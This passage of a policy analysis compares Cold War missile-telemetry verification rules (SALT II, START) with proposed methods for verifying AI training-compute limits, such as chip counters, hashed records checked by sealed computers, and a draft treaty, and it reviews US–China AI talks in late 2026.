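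Suppose the same fractions applied to the 100,000 chips in the example, which could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at full speed. A hidden fraction of 0.41 would be 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the whole limit. A hidden fraction of 0.059 would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run declared at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would stay under the limit even if all the hidden work were part of it. But to get the lower fraction, the verifier has to re-run the operator's work, which brings back the problem of protecting the model and data.

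### The chips' own counters

AI chips already measure their power, temperature, memory use and other conditions. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip, over 1,404 runs. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but with only 43 to 87% accuracy on the hardest disguised workloads. The readings do not include the model or its data, so they reveal less collateral information than a log of the calculations would.

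Rahman and Tajdari tested far more types of chip than the power experiments did, but they assumed nobody could tamper with the counters. An operator who owns the chips also controls the software that reads the counters, and could replay old readings or invent new ones. A treaty would need chips that prevent this even when a government is trying to break them.

Monitoring with counters and power meters also depends on training continuing to look different from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may weaken as developers use more computing to improve a finished model's answers and as methods of adapting models become more powerful. A limit on training alone might then miss much of the computing that makes a system capable, even if the classifiers worked perfectly.

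### Network traffic and ordinary encryption

Large training runs require chips to exchange a lot of data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of methods for checking AI agreements (MIRI's *Summary*) suggests that inspectors could use network activity to classify workloads, or that a treaty could limit the speed of connections between groups of chips.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that the traffic is of limited help, because training and inference can both require fast communication within a server. A verifier could count how many chips work together, but a government that controls all of them can split a large job into smaller ones that look innocent. A cloud company watching many unrelated customers has an easier task.

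Traffic between a data centre and its users reveals more about the users than about training. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an observer who cannot decrypt the messages can infer a user's topic from the size and timing of data packets. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work that identified the model from the timing of its output. A treaty that gave inspectors access to this traffic would expose a lot of collateral information without giving them a FLOP count.

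Encrypting missile telemetry was a departure from open broadcasting, but data centres encrypt messages to protect customers from criminals and spies, whether or not anyone is monitoring a treaty. Encrypted traffic at a data centre is therefore no evidence that its operator is hiding a training run.

If SALT II's rule against encryption that impedes verification were applied to AI, it could put almost every data centre under suspicion, because the encryption that protects data from thieves also hides it from inspectors. A ban on encryption would be worse, since it would expose the private data of people who have nothing to do with the treaty.

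A better rule would specify where and when the operator must make readable data available. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which messages arrive encrypted and a gateway decrypts them before passing them to the chips. A monitoring device could sit between the gateway and the chips. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, it could store the keys for a later secure check. Under such a rule, the grounds for suspicion would be a missing record or an unmonitored cable rather than encryption.

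### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose combining several kinds of evidence, in a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review. Verification would have to establish four things:

- the operator's declared work really happened as described
- the declared work follows the rules
- the known data centres did no large undeclared work
- there are no large hidden data centres

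They propose six layers of verification, each meant to address all four points largely independently of the others. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use external equipment, one to intercept network traffic and the other to measure power and other physical signals. The remaining three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

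Governments could set up the layers that rely on people fairly quickly, but how well those layers worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The six layers are therefore more a research plan than a system states could install now.

### Proving a claim without handing over the record

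*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, sets out one way of combining network monitoring with secret records. It assumes that the operator and the verifier are rival states that trust none of each other's chips. The operator commits to its records in advance, and the verifier later checks a random selection:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables copy the traffic going in and out. They calculate a hash of each batch, which is a short code that works like a fingerprint. If the data change, so does the hash, and nobody can practically recover the data from it.
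2. The devices send only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator an identical copy, so it can check that nothing else is leaving. The operator keeps the raw data.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre. Each side has computers there that it trusts, and these confirm that the data still produce the original hashes.
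5. The computers repeat the recorded calculations, compare the results with the record and check whether the work followed the rules.
6. If the computers agree with each other, they release a very short answer. If there is no problem, this could be only the list of hashes they checked.

The operator commits to all the records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. It cannot substitute a false record later, because the new data would not match the original hash. It therefore has to keep every record accurate, even though the sealed computers will examine only a small part of them.

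The draft follows a single inference request through these steps, but the same idea could apply to training. Suppose an operator declares a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and divides it into 10,000 equal segments. The operator commits to the code, the data and a saved copy of the model at the start and end of each segment. The verifier picks 30 segments. The sealed computers re-run each one from its starting copy, count the operations and check that the result matches the saved ending copy.

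If the operator has lied about a tenth of the segments, a verifier who checks 30 of them has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one false segment. Those checks repeat only 0.3% of the run, but at 40% utilisation they would still keep about 700 of the chips in the example busy for a month. Smaller segments would reduce the work.

Inspectors need more random checks to detect misreporting when it affects a smaller share of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affects 0.1% of records, however many records there are. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, random checks let the two sides raise the chance of detection without exposing every record to inspection.

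The method would still fail if the operator could route data past the monitoring devices, so guards and inspectors have to control the building, its cables and everyone who enters. The sealed computers must not share a weakness that one side could exploit. Each side also has to accept a small leak, because a device that deliberately reports a fault reveals one bit each time. The draft proposes that the two sides investigate once the number of faults reaches a set limit.

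The computers must also be able to repeat the calculations exactly. AI chips round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. According to the draft, the operator can solve this by recording details such as the software version, the arrangement of the chips and the number of requests processed together. The draft cites a demonstration, but it used a fairly small model and a program that was not designed for speed. If exact repetition fails in practice, the two sides will have to argue over whether a mismatch came from a technical fault or a false report.

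Much of the system has not been built. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device that would calculate and clean up the outgoing data, and they think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data. The verifier would have to enclose the whole training cluster or tap very fast internal connections. Engineers are still testing whether such taps would work at the required speeds.

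Researchers have tested the idea of releasing only a short answer more often than they have tested the complete system. In arms control, they have built equipment that measures radiation from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. In AI, the UK AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and OpenMined ran a pilot of confidential safety tests that used security features in chips. Baker and colleagues cite the pilot but expect that attackers could break current versions of these features. The participants were also cooperating, so the pilot did not test whether the method would work between hostile governments.

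Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed computers. They prove mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, but they are still slow to produce. In one test cited in the draft, a single A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens once. That may be acceptable for occasional checks of inference, but proving even a small sample of a large training run would take much more computation.

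Commitments also cover only the data centres that inspectors know about. An operator could pass every check at a declared site while training a forbidden model somewhere else. A rival would still need satellites, purchase records, informers or its own spies to find the other site.

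## How far does the telemetry precedent apply to AI compute?

Missile telemetry is a better guide to wording the rules of an AI treaty than to predicting whether rivals would sign one. A fixed list of data to hand over, like START's, would suit AI compute fairly well. But START's telemetry rules covered occasional tests of government-owned missiles, while the chips that train AI models mostly belong to companies, run day and night, and hold secrets a rival could use immediately.

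### The case for optimism

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made the hopeful argument two years before he led the RAND paper on six layers of checking. He considered rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and asked whether the likely objections to verification were any worse than the ones states had overcome for nuclear weapons. His test was fairly strict. He counted a problem as manageable only if states had adopted a nuclear verification system that faced a similar or greater difficulty, and had made it work.

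Baker concluded that concerns about secrecy would pass this test if researchers and governments prepared in advance. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work done on them. Governments would have to set up a limited verification system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once the political will existed. Inspectors and their equipment would still come close to sensitive machines, but states had accepted similar access at nuclear sites. By his rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

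Baker bases his advice to start small on the history of nuclear verification, in which each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. Inspectors checking that countries were not building nuclear weapons began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems, but several in the weaker ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on the sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the agency's inspections, and this persuaded governments to strengthen them.

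Telemetry fits this pattern only until 1991, because New START later dropped most of START's telemetry exchange. That strong verification systems started out weak does not show that most weak ones improve. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, still has no standing verification system. Nuclear inspections improved because a near-disaster frightened governments, and people who think a single secret training run could be catastrophic will not want to wait for a similar near-disaster in AI.

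Baker's count of failures also leaves out how New START broke down. He classed it among the strongest systems, and its inspectors had not missed a major violation, but Russia stopped letting them in.

Since 2023, researchers have made uneven progress on the preparations. Baker's original plan relied on mechanisms built into the chips, but by 2025 he and his colleagues relied on chips for only one of their six layers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is similarly cautious. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a long halt to the development of superintelligence. They cite a 2024 estimate that chip mechanisms able to withstand secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They left the estimate unchanged more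 than a year later because they knew of no significant progress. Until such mechanisms exist, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips.

The power-meter experiments of 2026 are more encouraging, though researchers have yet to try the method on a whole data centre.

### How monitoring can feed distrust

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more pessimistic. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing AI, and the benefit to both would be fewer surprises. He thinks even this agreement could get caught in a loop:

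1. The inspected state worries about what its rival could infer from the monitoring data, so it restricts them.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying.
3. The agreement's opponents at home use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more worried.

Software that helps a monitor find a forbidden run can also extract more information from the data the monitor is allowed to have. Over time, even simple reports that a laboratory has complied might reveal how often it runs large experiments. Gaps in chip use might show how reliable a country's computing is. The monitor could learn still more by combining these reports with satellite pictures, hiring records and data on power use. The inspected state also has to allow for future software, since a rival can store the data and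 analyse them again in ten years.

Telemetry similarly revealed more as analysts became more skilled. Soviet encryption led Turner to demand a total ban on encrypting telemetry, which Moscow was even less likely to accept than a partial ban.

But START interrupted the loop with a fixed list of readings, so the two sides did not have to argue about access again after every test. Daley proposes something comparable, which he calls filterability. Monitors would separate the proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government.

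Future analysis of recorded data is less of a concern for some AI secrets than for others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training method stolen two years after its use would need about nine times as much computing as the latest method to reach the same capability. The stolen method may therefore have little value by the time a rival's software can extract it from old power readings. The location of a military data centre, or how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, would stay sensitive for longer.

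Daley's last step, the demand for more proof, depends on politics at least as much as on technology. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. Toon and Humphrey disagreed in much the same way over SALT II.

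To limit such arguments, Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they commit to positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for a later test ban, but he thinks there will not be that much time for AI. START's playback demonstrations, held three years before the telemetry exchange began, are a quicker example.

Daley also doubts that AI rivals have as much reason to accept limits as the nuclear powers did. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on parity, because each side could destroy the other and expected to remain vulnerable itself. A government that believes its lead in AI will last and be decisive has little reason to warn its rival of anything, and would refuse even though the rival would welcome the warning.

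Parity was less obvious in the 1970s than it may seem now, since many American critics of SALT II thought superior throw-weight gave the Soviet Union a dangerous advantage. Governments could therefore sign agreements even when they disagreed about who was ahead. But neither side could expect a monopoly on long-range missiles, so the telemetry case does not show that a country would open its programme while it hoped to win outright. Daley's agreement is more plausible if neither government is sure that a lead would last.

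### Where missile tests and data centres differ

A missile test has a clear beginning and end. The tester announces it, the flight ends within an hour, and one set of tapes records it. A data centre runs continuously, so a treaty has to define which calculations belong to a single training run. Otherwise an operator could split a forbidden run into several legal ones, or give an old model a large amount of extra training. Scher and colleagues try to prevent the latter with a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models.

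START's timetable would also be much too slow. Delivering the tapes, complaining about them and answering the complaint could take 155 days in all. That mattered little for a missile that needed years to deploy, but a company can copy a finished AI model almost immediately. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

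On the other hand, a large training run lasts for weeks or months, so inspectors watching it live have time to object. Continuous monitoring is already used in nuclear inspection. According to IAEA figures quoted by Scher and colleagues, the agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors at nuclear sites around the world.

**Private ownership** of data centres probably wouldn't stop a government that wanted the treaty from imposing its rules. Governments could order their own missile testers to hand over tapes, whereas most large data centres belong to companies. Those companies would object, and some might sue. But the United States passed a law in 1998 to make companies comply with the ban on chemical weapons, and its nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

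Mixed use is a more serious problem, because a single cluster may run a chatbot, analyse intelligence and train a model for the army. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites admit fewer foreign visitors and rely more on automated monitoring. This would protect secrets, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it there. START also had exemptions, but it never let a tester encrypt the readings needed to calculate throw-weight. An AI treaty could similarly let a military cluster keep inspectors away from its work but require a verified total of the FLOP it used for training.

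The secrets themselves are easier to use, because a rival who copied a model could run it. How much this matters depends on the limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, 300 times less than the 3 × 10²⁶ limit used as an example earlier. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and the parameters of many were public. A rival would gain little by copying a model below that limit. Just below 3 × 10²⁶, inspectors would be dealing with far more valuable models. A strict limit is therefore safer to verify but harder to agree on, because both countries would have to give up much more.

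START began as a treaty between two countries that together had nearly all the missiles it limited. Chips are more widely spread. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country might catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together. An agreement would also have to cover Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to most treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

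Their solution is close to a bilateral treaty that other countries also join. The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would have to approve any surprise "challenge" inspection of a suspected site unanimously. Either country could therefore block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Treaty commissions during the Cold War had the same weakness, but START gave each side the right to certain inspections without the other's approval.

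Cryptography is the only thing that may make AI easier to monitor than missiles. A data centre might one day prove that it had kept to a FLOP limit without revealing the model, whereas in 1991 a country testing a missile could not prove its throw-weight without revealing its acceleration. Daley accepts that a well-designed proof can control what each answer reveals, but if a laboratory has to request a certificate for every large run, its rival still learns from the timing of the answers when the runs start and how long they take. Governments would also still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

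### Two rules for one encrypted cluster

The difference between SALT II's approach and START's is easiest to see by applying both to the same data centre. Suppose the treaty keeps the limit of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule modelled on SALT II might read:

> Each party may protect information about its AI compute by any method, including encryption, but may not deliberately deny the other party this information when doing so impedes verification of the treaty.

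A rule modelled on START would list the data instead:

> Every ten days, the operator of each cluster of more than 10,000 AI chips shall, whatever encryption the cluster uses:
>
> (a) report the number and type of chips in use and the electricity they consumed;
>
> (b) record each job's type and total FLOP, keep the record on site, and send the other party a hash of it; and
>
> (c) let sealed computers check any entries the other party chooses at random.

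The cluster is the 100,000-chip site from the earlier example. For 90 days it only answers customers' questions with existing models, which the treaty allows. It encrypts all its traffic, as most data centres do.

The SALT II version gives no clear answer. From outside, the rival can estimate only that the chips might have exceeded the limit. Encryption impedes verification because it prevents the rival from checking whether they did. If only the effect matters, the operator is breaking the treaty even though it has trained nothing. If motive matters, the operator has a good defence: it encrypts to protect customers, not to deny information deliberately. But an operator secretly training a forbidden model could say the same, and the rule gives no way to tell the two apart. To press the accusation, the rival would have to explain what it can and cannot see, which the Americans refused to do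 over the SS-25.

A literal reading leads to stranger results for a smaller cluster. An operator with only 20,000 of these chips would need about 174 days at full speed to reach the limit. Its encryption would hide nothing that mattered during the first 90 days, but the same encryption could become illegal a few months later, although the operator had changed nothing.

Under the START version, the innocent cluster can keep its encryption. Its operator sends the reports and hashes, and the sealed computers check a sample of the cluster's records. If the operator were training a forbidden model, it would have to falsify the records and risk being caught by a random check. If the operator sent nothing, the rival could complain about the missing report without revealing any intelligence.

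| What the encrypted cluster does | Rule modelled on SALT II | Rule modelled on START |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work, with accurate records | Unclear: depends on whether motive or effect counts | Complies |
| Forbidden training, with false records | Just as unclear from outside | Breach, which random checks may find |
| Permitted work, with a late or damaged record | Unclear, and the record makes no difference | Breach, which the operator can correct |
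| Any work at a site nobody declared | Breach if hiding the site impedes verification | Breach, because the required reports are missing |

The START version has drawbacks too. Thousands of honest operators would have to keep detailed records, and some would commit technical breaches because of a broken meter or a software fault. An AI treaty would need a rule like START's rule for replacing bad tapes, but with a much shorter deadline, perhaps two days.

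A fixed list can also become outdated. If the treaty limits only training, an operator could make a trained model much more capable by using extra computing to improve its answers, and report all of it accurately. A SALT II-style rule against encryption that impedes verification would not address this either, because there would be no limit on that computing to verify. START's commission adjusted its telemetry rules over several years, which is too slow for AI. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a FLOP limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

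The best reason to also keep a ban on concealment is that nobody will send reports from hidden sites. A rule against disguising large buildings or their cooling systems would help the other side find such sites without casting suspicion on routine encryption.

### The concealment clause in a draft AI treaty

Scher and colleagues' full draft treaty protects national technical means in language taken almost directly from SALT I. Under Article X, parties may not interfere with each other's technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". SALT I exempted some existing practices from this ban, but the draft's clause exempts none. The draft's first ten articles also contain no equivalent of SALT II's rule on encryption. Because data centres already encrypt so much, governments could disagree about whether routine encryption counts as deliberate concealment.

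Unlike SALT I, the draft defines national technical means, and the definition covers "cyber" capabilities as well as satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals. If hacking into a data centre counts as a technical means, an operator who repairs the weakness the hackers used might be interfering with verification. The draft protects only methods consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, but governments disagree about how those principles apply to spying by computer. It would be safer to protect only observation from outside a site.

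The rest of the draft is closer to START. Each party would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, into declared facilities and register them. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and each party would update it at least every 90 days. Operators planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would first have to report their code, data and expected FLOP, then wait for approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The drafters cite START's telemetry exchange as a precedent for declaring what chips are doing.

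Article VII also requires no accusation. If the technical body decides it cannot verify how certain chips are being used, the operator must switch them off. The encrypted cluster in the example could stay on only if its operator gave the inspectors enough evidence. An equivalent rule in 1983 would have banned Soviet missile test flights until the Americans could read the telemetry.

That rule is powerful, but either member of the Executive Council could veto the technical body's decision. The draft might therefore work well against smaller countries but badly against the two that matter most.

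It also protects secrets unevenly. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of a training facility, but the technical body could ask for copies of a model during and after training, and would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, this means the US government could receive a Chinese company's model. START's negotiators protected the tester's secrets more carefully. The low training limit reduces the damage, but a government that wanted a higher limit would also need a much stricter rule on copies.

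The drafters acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, which is close to Baker's advice.

### US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI risks, but they have announced nothing that resembles verification. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and said it would meet by November.

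At the end of September, the White House had not specified which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

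Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there and share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for better coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

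The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

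These accounts describe no limit on training, no inspections of data centres and no exchange of data about chips. An unwritten promise about military decisions would be especially hard to verify, because an outsider usually cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved it. The dialogue may become more specific, since the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

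The incident channel could still become the limited first system that Baker recommended. To use it, each government would need the power to make companies report and officials who understood the reports, both of which a later treaty would also need. But each government would learn only what the other chose to report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He said the United States was ahead in AI but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. That makes talks difficult, but it also leaves room for doubt that any lead will last, which Daley's agreement needs.

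American chip controls make the next step harder. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. A rule further limiting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). If China handed over a register like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, the Americans could see which restricted chips had reached China and how many chips China had made itself. They could use this information to tighten the controls, so China would have good reason to withhold the register until the two governments settled their dispute over chips.
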